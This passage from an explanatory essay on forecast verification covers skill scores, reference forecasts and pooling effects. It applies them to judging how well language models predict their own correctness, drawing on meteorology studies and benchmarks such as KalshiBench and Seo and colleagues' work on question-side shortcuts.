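| 80% after a wet day, 20% after a dry one | 0.16 | −0.02 |

The company could truthfully advertise its forecasts as 35% better than climatology. But it looks only at yesterday's weather, and anyone who did the same and kept good records would forecast slightly better.

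The last reference in the table is a combination of climatology and persistence. It gives persistence a weight of 0.6 and climatology a weight of 0.4, so after a wet day it forecasts 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%. The best weight for persistence is the correlation between one day and the next, which is 0.6 here. In general, if the variance of the outcomes is v and the correlation is r, the mean squared errors are:

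climatology: v
persistence: 2(1 − r)v
best combination: (1 − r²)v

Persistence beats climatology when r is above 0.5. The combination is at least as good as either, and strictly better than both whenever r is between 0 and 1.

In *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, Murphy (1992) used results of this kind to argue for a stricter standard. Meteorologists already agreed that the reference should be the most accurate naive method, and they had known for about 30 years that a linear combination of climatology and persistence was more accurate than either alone. They still used one or the other, and Murphy expected many published skill scores to fall if they switched to the combination.

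Knaff and Landsea (1997) built such a reference forecast for El Niño in *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme*. It comb"climatology, persistence and the recent month-to-month trend", ingredients they chose so that the scheme's accuracy couldn't be attributed to any understanding of the physics. If a physical model can't beat this scheme, its forecasts are not yet evidence that its physics helps.

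### Replacing the base rate with a better forecast

A stronger reference can also replace the base rate in the decomposition itself. Siegert's comparison of three scores makes this easy. Call the issued forecast p, its recalibrated version q and the reference r, and write B(p) for the Brier score of p, and so on:

reliability = B(p) − B(q)
resolution = B(r) − B(q)
uncertainty = B(r)

They add up to B(p) for any reference forecast r. Resolution then measures how much the recalibrated forecast improves on r, and the skill score is still (resolution − reliability)/uncertainty.

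Recalibration changes the rain company's forecasts of 75% and 25% to 80% and 20%. The company's resolution is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09 against climatology and 0.16 − 0.16 = 0 against the combination, which leaves only the reliability penalty in the second comparison. That penalty is 0.0025 in both comparisons because it doesn't involve the reference.

With an arbitrary reference, resolution can be negative, which Murphy's original formula doesn't allow. Siegert suggests using the reference as the recalibrated forecast in that case. Resolution is then zero, which means that the issued forecast adds nothing to the reference.

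Siegert tried the method on forecasts of average European summer temperature from 1983 to 2009. The score was the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to a range of temperatures. The forecasts scored 0.138 degrees, against 0.215 for climatology. But summers had been getting warmer, so each summer's temperature helped to predict the next. A reference that used the previous summer's temperature scored 0.179. Replacing climatology with this reference cut the forecasts' resolution from 0.079 to 0.043 and their skill score from about 0.36 to about 0.23. Siegert called the reference "persistence", but it gave the previous summer's temperature a weight of only 0.55, so it was a combination of the kind Murphy recommended.

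Siegert proposes that the reference should be the fallback, the easily available forecast people would use if they didn't have the one under test. The long-run average, or climatology, is often a poor choice by that standard. For a model's self-prediction, the fallback could be a forecast from someone who has read the question. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Exeter and Britain's Met Office, also uses "resolution" to mean improvement over a reference forecast, with climatology as only one example of a reference.

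### What can go wrong with a skill score

Skill depends on the reference because forecasts that need no skill can have different scores. Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that no proper score that averages a separate penalty for each yes-or-no forecast can score them all the same. For example, if an event happens 60% of the time, always saying 60% gets a Brier score of 0.24 and always saying 50% gets 0.25. Neither takes any skill, but a proper score must give the first a better result because it is closer to the truth.

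They recommend requiring a forecast to beat the best score that any unskilled forecast could get. Under the Brier score, the best unskilled forecast is a constant one rather than a random one. Low B's skill score is −0.21 against the base rate, which is a constant forecast, but 0.40 against the Scrambled forecaster, which assigned 100% and 0% at random. They also suggest dropping the word "skill" and just publishing the scores of the competing forecasts.

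Dividing by the reference's score also makes the skill score sensitive to small differences when the reference's score is near zero. If a model gets 99% of its answers right, always forecasting 99% has a Brier score of 0.0099. A forecaster whose Brier score is 0.01 worse then has a skill score of about −1, although the same gap on B's questions would lower its skill score by only 0.04. If every answer is right, the base-rate forecast is perfect and the skill score is undefined. CAWCR's guide warns that the Brier skill score is unstable in small samples, and that rarer events need larger samples.

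The ratio is also biased. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, considered two forecasters whose errors followed the same bell curve, so neither was better. The expected skill score of one against the other should be zero, but with N forecasts it is −2/(N − 2), which is −0.25 for 10 forecasts and about −0.02 for 100. A simulation with Brier scores also showed a bias in small samples. The bias arises because the reference score is in the denominator, where an unusually low value changes the ratio more than an unusually high one.

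Wheatcroft recommends reporting the plain difference between the two scores, which is unbiased. A researcher can check whether a difference could be luck with the *bootstrap*, which involves drawing a new sample of the same size from the cases, with repeats allowed, recalculating the average difference, and doing this many times. If the difference keeps its sign in nearly all the samples, luck is an unlikely explanation. But a plain difference is harder to compare between easy and hard sets of cases, so it helps to publish the reference's score beside it.

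A skill score of 0.167 may also understate how close the forecaster came to the best achievable forecast. If the model answers partly at random, even a perfect forecast of its chances of being right incurs a penalty, so recalibrated B could already be as good as any forecast made in advance. Wheatcroft makes the same objection about weather forecasts, which can't reach a score of 1 because measurements of today's atmosphere contain errors.

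Finally, the ratio can reward dishonest forecasts even when the underlying score is proper, if the reference is the base rate of the sample itself. The outcomes then affect the denominator as well as the numerator. For example, a forecaster with four questions may be certain, correctly, that the model will get one right and two wrong, and think the last is a toss-up. If the model gets the last one right, the base rate will be 50% and the reference will score 0.25. If the model gets it wrong, the base rate will be 25% and the reference will score 0.1875, so the same error will lower the skill score more. Forecasting 43% on the last question instead of an honest 50% therefore raises the expected skill score from 0.708 to 0.714.

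The temptation nearly disappears in large samples. If there are 400 questions and the forecaster knows that the model will get 100 right and 299 wrong, the best report for the last one is 49.8%. For smaller samples, Jolliffe and Stephenson note that the skill score stays proper if the base rate comes from other data, which fixes the denominator. Wheatcroft's plain difference also solves this problem. The forecaster can't influence the reference's score, so the honest report is still best after that score is subtracted.

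### KalshiBench

A recent test of AI models shows that a skill score can add much to a report of accuracy but must be read carefully. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a set of questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on future events. Nel gave 300 of the questions to five of the strongest models of late 2025. They covered sport, politics, entertainment and other public events, and all resolved after the models' training data ended. The answer was "yes" to 40% of them, so always forecasting 40% would give a Brier score of 0.24.

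| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.227 | 0.057 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.339 | −0.407 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.346 | −0.437 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.347 | −0.446 |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 65.3% | 0.433 | −0.799 |

Unlike Finley, all five models were more accurate than someone who always said "no", who would have been right 60% of the time. But only Claude's probabilities scored better than forecasting the base rate every time. The other four models scored slightly or considerably worse than picking a probability at random between 0% and 100%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.333.

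Those four results are probably too harsh. Nel asked each model for a yes-or-no answer and for its confidence that the answer was "yes". The published accuracy figures imply that GPT-5.2 answered "no" about 230 times, yet it gave "yes" a probability below 50% only once. It seems to have reported its confidence in whichever answer it chose, so a confident "no" counted as a confident "yes". DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi show a smaller mismatch of the same kind, while Claude's answers and probabilities mostly agree. GPT-5.2 would look overconfident either way, since its average confidence was 80% and its accuracy was 65%. But misunderstanding the request may explain more of the size of the negative skill scores than bad forecasting does.

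Claude's positive skill score depends on a reference forecast that is easy to beat. Nel notes that prediction markets often achieve Brier scores of 0.12 to 0.18. If Kalshi's prices had scored 0.18 on these questions, Claude's skill score against them would have been −0.26.

The outcomes in KalshiBench are events in the world, such as a team winning a match, rather than facts about the model. The benchmark therefore doesn't test self-knowledge, despite the paper's title.

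## How a mix of easy and hard questions creates apparent skill

The base rate is an especially weak reference forecast when the cases come from groups with different base rates. Someone who knows only that it rains more in one town than in another will beat the combined average for the two towns, even if they can't forecast the weather in either.

In *Measuring forecast skill*, the meteorologists Hamill and Juras (2006) imagined a planet covered by ocean except for two small islands. Nobody there can forecast the weather, so the best anyone can do is know the local climate. Daily high temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on α on the warm island and −α on the cold one. The event to forecast is a high above zero.

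Forecasters who know only their own island's climate should have zero skill. Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days on each island, pooled the results and calculated skill in the usual way. Skill was about zero when the two climates were the same and rose as the climates became more different.

The rise is easy to calculate if the forecasters always state the exact frequency of the event on their island. Call that frequency P on the warm island, which makes it 1 − P on the cold one. The forecasts on either island then have an expected Brier score of P(1 − P). The base rate for both islands together is 50%, so the reference forecast scores 0.25 and the skill score is

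1 − P(1 − P)/0.25 = (2P − 1)²

The pooled AUROC works out as P itself.

| α | P | Pooled skill score | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.91 | 0.98 |

On either island alone, the skill score is 0 and the AUROC is 0.50 in every row. In a conference abstract, Hamill and Juras called the pooled result "fictitiously high skill" and an example of Simpson's paradox, in which pooled data show a pattern that is absent or reversed in each group. Real differences between forecasters also become harder to see as α grows, because good and mediocre forecasters both get nearly perfect scores.

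### Uneven weights and real rain

Pooling also gives some places more weight than others. Hamill and Juras illustrate this in a set of slides with one forecast at each of two locations. At location A, the event has a long-run frequency of 5%, the forecast is 5%, and the event doesn't happen. The skill score is zero because the forecast is the same as climatology. At location B, the long-run frequency is 25%, the forecast is again 5%, and again the event doesn't happen. The skill score there is 1 − 0.05²/0.25² = 0.96. The average of the two is 0.48, but pooling them gives

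1 − (0.05² + 0.05²)/(0.05² + 0.25²) = 0.923

Location B dominates because climatology's penalty is 25 times as large there. Richling, Grieger and Rust (2023), in *Decomposition of skill scores for conditional verification*, give the general rule. The pooled skill score is the sum, over the groups, of

(group's share of cases) × (reference's score in the group / reference's overall score) × (group's skill score)

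In one invented example, a forecaster has a skill score of 0.15 on the half of the cases with small errors and 0.08 on the half with large errors. Halving the forecaster's error score on the small-error cases raises the overall skill score only from 0.09 to 0.13, while halving it on the large-error cases raises the overall score to 0.51.

Hamill and Juras found a large effect in real forecasts too. They scored 25 years of January and February rain forecasts for the continental United States using Gilbert's measure of skill at forecasting tornadoes, now called the equitable threat score. The score was 0.415 when they put every place into one table. It was about 0.28 when they sorted the places into six groups by how often it rained, scored each group separately and averaged the results.

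Their main remedy is this separate scoring. Another is to choose an event that is equally common everywhere, such as a temperature above the local median. They also advise researchers to check that any measure they plan to use gives a purely climatological forecast a score of zero.

A simpler fix is to keep a single skill score but use each place's own climatology as the reference for that place. The islanders then score zero, as they should, but places with less certain weather still affect the score more. Averaging separate skill scores corrects this weighting, but a few unusual results can distort the average when the groups are small.

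Hamill and Juras accept that a pooled score can be calculated against the pooled climate, but argue that it shouldn't be. Location affects the chance of rain, so it should be one of the predictors, and leaving it out leads people to see skill where there is none. They quote the statistician W. G. Cochran, who warned in 1954 against adding up tables of counts when the event's probability varies from table to table.

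### A forecaster who sees only the topic

The same thing can happen with forecaster B. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 questions are about geography and 500 are about sport, and that the model gets 80% of the geography questions and 40% of the sport questions right. A *topic reader* is a forecaster that uses only the topic of each question and the model's record on past questions. It forecasts 80% for every geography question and 40% for every sport question.

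The topic reader has a Brier score of 0.20, a resolution of 0.04 and an AUROC of 0.71. Its skill score against the overall base rate is 0.167. B reached the same figures after recalibration. But the topic reader's forecasts don't show which of two geography questions the model is more likely to get right. If the reference forecast is each topic's own base rate, the topic reader has zero skill because its forecasts are the same as the reference.

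The AUROC of 0.71 comes entirely from comparing answers on different topics. Of the 240,000 possible pairs of a right answer and a wrong one, 58% have one answer about geography and the other about sport. The topic reader ranks six out of seven of those pairs correctly. In the remaining pairs, both answers are on the same topic and it gives them the same forecast, so its AUROC within each topic is 0.50.

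One can separate the two sources of resolution by grouping the questions by topic as well as by forecast. Let nₜ be the number of questions on topic t and ōₜ the model's success rate on them. Let nₜₖ and ōₜₖ be the number and success rate of the questions on topic t that received forecast k. Then

resolution between topics = Σ(nₜ/N)(ōₜ − ō)²
resolution within topics = Σ(nₜₖ/N)(ōₜₖ − ōₜ)²

The between-topic part measures how much success rates vary from topic to topic, and the within-topic part measures how much they vary from one forecast value to another on the same topic.

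We can't tell from B's overall record how much of the second part it has. The table shows two ways B could have earned that record, with the number of right answers in each group.

| | Geography, B says 90% | Geography, B says 50% | Sport, B says 90% | Sport, B says 50% | Resolution within topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B follows the topic | 400 of 500 | none | none | 200 of 500 | 0 |
| B ignores the topic | 250 of 250 | 150 of 250 | 150 of 250 | 50 of 250 | 0.04 |

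In both rows, B's answers are right 80% of the time when it forecasts 90% and 40% of the time when it forecasts 50%. Its Brier score, reliability, resolution and AUROC are therefore the same in each row. But in the top row its forecasts are no more informative than the topic reader's, while in the bottom row they separate right answers from wrong ones equally well on both topics.

Siegert's method of comparing scores gives the same split. The overall base rate scores 0.24 and the topic reader scores 0.20, so the resolution between topics is 0.04. Recalibrating B separately on each topic gives a score of 0.20 in the top row and 0.16 in the bottom row. The resolution within topics is the improvement on the topic reader's score, so it is 0 in the top row and 0.04 in the bottom row.

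The two parts add up to the resolution of the forecast and the topic label used together, which can be higher than the forecast's own resolution. In the bottom row they add up to 0.08, although B's own resolution is still 0.04. The part between topics depends only on the topics, so it would be 0.04 for any forecaster, even A with its constant 60%. Only the part within topics is evidence about the forecaster. Allen, Ferro and Kwasniok (2023), in *A conditional decomposition of proper scores*, develop a related way to trace a forecast's information to its sources, which they describe as a generalization of the analysis of variance.

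Pooling can also hide a real ability. Janes, Longton and Pepe show that it can make a medical test look worse than it is, for example when two groups of patients have the same rate of disease but different typical readings. Similarly, a model that sounded more confident about sport than about geography for no good reason could rank its answers well within each topic and still have a poor pooled AUROC.

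### Question-side shortcuts

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, argue that this problem has inflated published results on language models. They studied attempts to predict, before LLaMA-3-8B (an open model from Meta) had answered a question, whether its answer would be right. They identified three main shortcuts that let a predictor succeed by using information about the question alone:

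- **Flawed questions** have several right answers but only one in the answer key. One question asks what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in, and the key accepts only "physics", though Bernoulli also worked in mathematics and medicine. A predictor can learn that questions about people's fields often end in a mark of "wrong", which is a fact about the answer key.
- **Domain** is the counterpart of geography and sport. ParaRel, a set of factual questions, has 31 domains, and LLaMA's success rate varied widely between them.
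- **Question type** matters because some questions are easier to guess. On a set called Mintaka, LLaMA got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right but only 40% of those with numerical answers.

They also mention questions whose answers change over time, such as "How old is Barack Obama?", and suspect that other shortcuts remain undiscovered.

The SelfAware dataset is an extreme case. It tests whether a model can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" Seo and colleagues point out that the labels are the same for every model, regardless of what it knows. A good reader could therefore get a perfect score without knowing anything about the model.

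To measure all the shortcuts at once, they used sBERT, a small sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters that converts a question into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They trained a small neural network to predict from these numbers whether LLaMA would answer correctly. The network learned from LLaMA's past results but had no access to LLaMA's activations, so they attributed the network's success to information in the question.

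The encoder's AUROC was 0.83 on ParaRel, 0.70 on HotpotQA, 0.69 on Explain, 0.68 on both HaluEval and SimpleQuestions, and 0.67 on Mintaka. The questions in most of these datasets call for short factual answers, while those in Explain call for an explanation of a person, place or work. Earlier studies had reported AUROCs above 0.80 as evidence that models' internal states reveal upcoming errors, but the encoder exceeded 0.80 on ParaRel without using any internal states.

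Seo and colleagues then trained the same kind of network as a probe on LLaMA's activations. They subtracted the encoder's AUROC from the probe's and treated the difference as the contribution of self-awareness. They repeated the comparison on four of the sets after trying to remove shortcuts. To control for question type, they dropped yes-or-no and numerical questions from Mintaka. From HotpotQA, they dropped comparison questions, which ask for a yes or no or a choice between two options. To control for domain, they trained the predictors on some domains and tested them on others.

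| Questions | Encoder's AUROC | Probe's AUROC | Difference | Share of remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 35% |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 30% |
| Mintaka | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 31% |
| Mintaka, fewer types | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 32% |
| Mintaka, fewer types and new domains | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 29% |
| HotpotQA | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 35% |
| HotpotQA, no comparisons | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 40% |
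| Explain | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 50% |
| Explain, new domains | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 17% |

(The differences come from unrounded AUROCs. The paper prints 0.085 for the first Mintaka difference, but its own AUROCs give 0.104. It also gives two figures for the encoder on HotpotQA, 0.70 and 0.68.)

The controls lowered both predictors' AUROCs on every set. The gap between them widened on every set except Explain, where it shrank by more than half. Seo and colleagues conclude that predictors make more use of information about the model when the question alone is less informative. They report similar trends for the larger LLaMA-3-70B. For that model on ParaRel, the encoder's AUROC was 0.86 and the probe's was 0.90, an even narrower gap than for the smaller model.

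### What the subtraction leaves out

Differences in AUROC are hard to compare across sets because the room for improvement varies. A probe can beat an encoder with an AUROC of 0.83 by at most 0.17, but it can beat one with an AUROC of 0.58 by up to 0.42. The last column of the table divides the difference by this maximum (1 minus the encoder's AUROC), which gives a skill score with the encoder as the reference forecast. By that measure, the probe did about as well after the controls as before them on ParaRel, Mintaka and HotpotQA, so the larger differences in AUROC are not good evidence that the probe had started to use more information about the model.

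The choice of measure matters even more on HotpotQA. Without the comparison questions, the probe's advantage was 0.18 in AUROC but only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy. LLaMA got 29% of the remaining questions right, so accuracy is a poor guide here, as it was for Finley's tornado forecasts.

Subtraction also goes wrong when the two predictors use different information. B and the topic reader both have an AUROC of 0.71, so subtraction gives B no credit in either of its two possible records. That is correct if B follows the topic, but if B ignores it, combining B's forecasts with the topic would give an AUROC of 0.81, so B adds a good deal of information.

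To avoid this mistake, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed training one probe on the baseline information alone and another on the baseline and the model's activations together, then comparing the two. They were studying how well activations predict a word's part of speech, with the word itself as the baseline. Activations that revealed the part of speech only when the word left it ambiguous would do worse than the baseline. Subtracting the baseline's score from theirs would then give a negative result, even though they contained exactly the information the baseline lacked.

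The change affected their results for ELMo, an early language model. With subtraction, ELMo's first layer appeared to hold 0.20 bits of information about part of speech beyond the baseline, and its second layer 0.16. With the combined probe, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the second layer's apparent weakness came from losing information that the baseline already supplied. Seo and colleagues don't report a predictor that combines the encoder's numbers with LLaMA's activations, so the differences they measure could understate what the activations add.

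The differences could also overstate self-awareness, because the encoder is weak. The method assumes that the encoder captures the same information about the question as LLaMA's activations do. That is plausible for simple properties, such as whether the question is about films, but less so for how well known a particular film is, which also affects whether a model can answer. If the encoder misses information that is in the question, the probe's use of that information counts as self-awareness. A larger language model could probably extract much more from the same question.

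The control for domain doesn't remove this problem. On ParaRel, the predictors learned from 15 domains and were then tested on 16 others. The encoder loses most of its advantage on unfamiliar domains, but some of those domains are still harder than others. If the probe can tell from LLaMA's activations that a new domain is hard, it gets credit for resolution between domains. Calculating AUROC separately in each domain and averaging, as Hamill and Juras recommend, would show whether the probe can also tell right answers from wrong ones within a domain.

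Seo and colleagues also tested a simpler signal, the average probability of LLaMA's most likely first tokens when it was told to answer in one word. On ParaRel's new domains, this average had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.70 for the probe. They argue that it mostly reflects the model, because a single number can hold little information about the question. But the topic reader's forecast is also a single number, and all of its resolution comes from the question's topic, so a simple signal can still track mainly which questions are hard.

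### Knowing one's weak topics

A natural objection to scoring within topics is that it ignores real self-knowledge. A person who said "I'm bad at sport questions" would seem to be showing self-knowledge, so by this argument a model that correctly identifies sport as one of its weak topics should get credit too.

In that case, the model knows its track record, which the topic reader or anyone else keeping score can look up. As with the student who knows that her Latin is weak, a successful forecast may rest on self-knowledge but isn't evidence of it.

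Seo and colleagues give an example that separates the two. In it, a model knows little history but does know about Abraham Lincoln. A human with the same knowledge could feel that they knew the answer to a question about Lincoln, while a predictor that relied on the question's domain would predict failure. The person's advantage over that predictor would appear as resolution within the topic of history.

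A defender of the objection could point out that the scorekeeper has seen the model's results and the model may not have. If the model still knows that it is weak at sport, it could have learned this from training on its own past results, from text about what language models are bad at, or from noticing that the questions are obscure. An outsider could use the same evidence. The model could instead detect gaps in its memory as it reads each question, which would be self-knowledge. But a model that could do this should usually also be able to tell which sport questions it can answer, and so have some resolution within the topic.

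If a model fails every question on a topic, a comparison within that topic has no correct answers to separate from wrong ones. The model then gets no credit for correctly forecasting failure, even if it did so by detecting a gap in its knowledge. Researchers can look for such cases by comparing models that are weak on different topics. If each model recognizes its own weak topics, general knowledge of which topics are hard would not explain it.

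The test also depends on how finely one divides the topics. Geography could become European geography, then European rivers, and eventually a separate topic for every question. If the base rates came from the same answers that the forecasts are about, a topic with one question would have a base rate of 0% or 100%, so the reference would be perfect and no forecast could show skill against it. Hamill and Juras warn of a milder version in weather forecasting, where a climatology calculated from a small sample of the days under test looks more accurate than it is.

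The solution is to calculate the topic base rates from other questions. Dividing topics more finely then helps the topic reader only if the model's record on some questions about, for example, European rivers predicts its success on new ones. An outsider could learn this without access to the model's internal states, so it belongs in the reference forecast.

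## A reference forecaster that sees only the question

The topic reader knows only the topic of each question. Someone who read the whole question could also judge how obscure the subject is, how many steps the answer takes and whether a guess might succeed. A self-prediction may therefore beat the topic reader even if it reflects only what a careful reader could work out from the question.

An *input-only reference forecaster* is a predictor that reads a question and gives a probability that the target model will answer it correctly. It may learn from how the target and other models did on other questions. It may not see the target's answer to this question, the reasoning behind that answer or the activations that produced it. It also may not have the target's weights, because anyone who has them can run the model and obtain all three. Nor does it get the answer key for this question, though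 it may happen to know the answer. As *100 instances is all you need* (2024) points out, someone who already had the right answer would have no need to ask the model.

AI researchers call such a forecaster an *assessor*. Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022) introduced the term in *Training on the Test Set* for a model that estimates the probability of each possible result from descriptions of the AI system and the problem. The assessor learns from the system's individual test results, which researchers usually only average. They wanted every deployed system to come with its own assessor, so that users could tell in advance where the system would fail.

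The rules for assessors vary. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) sets up a competition in which assessors may not use the target's outputs but may use its activations while it reads the question, so a probe could enter. In a test of self-knowledge, a probe belongs on the target's side of the comparison, because it reads the target's internal states. The competition's baseline assessors are closer to what we need, because they forecast before the target has seen the question. *PredictaBoard* also provides the graded answers of 41 models to 11,383 multiple-choice questions, which a reference forecaster can learn from.

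### Names, other models' answers and repeated samples

It is fair to give the forecaster the target's name. A forecaster that has learned from many models' records needs the name, because without it the forecaster could predict only how well models do on average. The forecaster can also use the name to draw on public knowledge, for example that an old model is bad at arithmetic.

Pooling records from several models adds little if the forecaster already has a long record of the target. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, trained a single assessor on the records of 15 models, with a label to identify each one. Its average AUROC was 0.838, compared with 0.839 for 15 separate assessors. Pooling helped more in *Generalized Correctness Models*, raising AUROC by 0.041 on average, but those predictors also saw the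 target's answers.

Other models' answers to the same question are a bigger problem. Suppose a second model also gets 600 of our 1,000 questions right, and the two models are both right or both wrong on 80% of them. Ashuach and colleagues found about that much agreement on factual questions. The target is right 83% of the time when the second model is right, and 25% of the time when it is wrong. A forecaster that used only the second model's result on each question would have a Brier score of 0.158, far better than B's 0.21.

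That forecaster needs the answer key to know whether the second model was right. Ungraded answers can help too, since models are more likely to disagree on hard questions. Either way, the comparison tests how far the target differs from other models rather than what a reader could tell from the question. A target that detected a gap in its memory would get no credit if other models had the same gap. *Strangers to Themselves* uses other models' average behaviour to measure how much of a model's behaviour is specific to it, and doesn't require a self-prediction to beat that average. It is best to keep other models' answers to the present question for a separate comparison of this kind.

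The reference forecaster can't use repeated samples from the target, because they are the target's own answers to the present question. If the target always answers in the same way, one sample reveals the answer it will give. If it answers partly at random, an outsider with the answer key could run it 30 times and measure its chance of success directly. A user may still want to know whether agreement among samples forecasts better than the model's stated confidence, but that is a separate question about which method is worth the computation it takes.

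### From the base rate to a trained reader

The weakest reference forecaster worth considering uses the overall base rate, and the next weakest uses topic base rates. A slightly better informed one uses surface features of the question, such as its length or the words in it. TF-IDF, a common method, gives a word more weight if it is frequent in the question and rare in other questions. A classifier then learns which words tend to appear in questions the AI gets wrong. According to *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, probes predicted success on mathematics and coding problems substantially better than question length or TF-IDF did. Those two baselines are easy to beat, because a one-line problem in ordinary words can be very hard.

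A sentence encoder with a classifier can recognize questions with similar meanings even if they have no words in common. Seo and colleagues used this method to match some published results for probes.

Another approach is to ask several other models how likely each is to answer the question correctly, and average their replies. This average draws on those models' knowledge of the subject and needs the target's record only for recalibration. It may also reflect any access those models have to their own memories. That is allowed because none of it comes from the target, but it means the forecast may use more than the question itself. The forecast's strength depends on how good the models' confidence is and how closely the gaps in their knowledge match the target's, so it could be weaker than an encoder.

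A language model fine-tuned on the target's record combines knowledge of the world with knowledge of the target. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, the predictor sees a question and the target's name and predicts whether the target will answer correctly. It learns from about 10,000 graded examples, and its forecast is the probability it gives to "yes". Kadavath and colleagues trained their P(IK) forecasts in much the same way, but used the same model as predictor and target.

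Zhou and colleagues instead built assessors on ratings of each question's demands. They had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales from 0 to 5, covering demands such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. A further rating measured how hard the answer was to guess. For each target, they trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are averaged) to learn which demands led to failure. The ratings were the same for every target, so anything an assessor learned about its particular target came from that target's record.

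The table gives average AUROCs across the 15 targets, with more weight on the more accurate ones. Most of the figures come from the 2025 preprint of *General Scales*, but those for three ratings (how unusual a question is, how long it takes and how hard it is to guess) come from the published study's supplement.

| Forecaster | New questions, familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
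|---|---|---|---|
| Overall base rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Three ratings | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| All 19 ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |

(The word embeddings are a simpler relative of the sentence encoder. They average a list of numbers for each word in the question. The fine-tuned model was LLaMA-3.1-8B.)

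The ranking of the methods depends on how familiar the material is. On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model and the full ratings tie, although fine-tuning took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each target, while the random forest took four seconds on a laptop, not counting the time to produce the ratings. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the ratings do clearly better, and the embeddings do worse than guessing. That may be because leaving an easy benchmark out of the training questions makes the forecasts for it too low.

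GPT-4o was also one of the 15 targets, and the ratings predicted its success better than that of any other target, with an AUROC of 0.882. A reference for GPT-4o shouldn't rely on GPT-4o's own assessment of the questions. This overlap probably mattered little here, because the embeddings and the fine-tuned LLaMA also did best on GPT-4o.

People who read the questions would be a poor substitute for these programs. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an online challenge in which people forecast GPT-4's success only slightly better than chance. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) cites an assessor that outperformed models' own confidence on more than 100 tasks.

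No candidate is strongest everywhere, so the safest choice is to combine several and fit the combination on separate questions. Murphy gave weather forecasters similar advice about climatology and persistence.

### How a stronger reference can reverse the verdict

Suppose 500 of our 1,000 questions are short and 500 are long, and the model gets 70% of the short ones and 50% of the long ones right. Half of the questions on each topic are about well-known subjects, and the rest are about obscure ones. In geography, the model gets 96% of the well-known questions and 64% of the obscure ones right. In sport, it gets 60% and 20% right. The table compares B with readers that use different features of the questions.

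| Reference | Its Brier score | B's skill score | Recalibrated B's skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall base rate | 0.240 | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| Reader of length | 0.230 | 0.087 | 0.130 |
| Reader of topic | 0.200 | −0.050 | 0 |
| Reader of topic and fame | 0.167 | −0.256 | −0.196 |

B's forecasts are the same in every row. A researcher who stopped at length would report that the model knows something about its own success, while one who went on to topic and fame would report that a simple reader does better. (B may still add something to a reader that beats it, as it would if it ignored the topic.)

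The same could happen with the real forecasters. On familiar tasks, a self-prediction with an AUROC of 0.82 would score higher than the word embeddings and lower than the fine-tuned model.

### A forecaster that could simulate the model

If a stronger reference forecaster is always a better test, it is hard to say how strong it should be. Suppose the target model always gives the same answer to the same question. With its weights and the answer key fixed, its success depends only on the question. A forecaster with a copy of the weights, the right answers and unlimited computing power could run the model in advance and never be wrong. Even a model with perfect access to itself could not beat that forecaster at predicting its own success.

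Keeping the weights secret doesn't fully answer this objection. Some rule still maps each question to a success or a failure. With a long enough record, an unlimited forecaster could in principle search every possible model for the ones that fit it.

Randomness in the answers doesn't give self-prediction much of an advantage either. Zhou and colleagues note that many language models vary their answers even at "temperature 0", the setting meant to prevent this. But an unlimited forecaster could calculate the exact chance of success on each question, and no forecast made before the model starts answering has a better expected Brier score. A self-prediction could do better only if it shared some of the random choices that lead to the answer, for example if the model stated its confidence halfway through solving the problem.

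The objection would apply to people as well. A being that could simulate a student's brain would predict her exam results at least as well as she could, but we wouldn't conclude that she can't tell which answers she knows. The objection does show that "better than any forecaster that sees only the question" is an impossible standard. The argument's third premise requires a comparison with a *strong* forecaster, so the premise has no definite meaning until someone specifies how strong.

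Cryptographers faced the same problem. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted coded messages. In classical information theory, the coded messages are as informative about the enemy's plans as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decode them. In practice, they are useless without the key. Cryptographers therefore ask what an adversary with limited computing power could learn.

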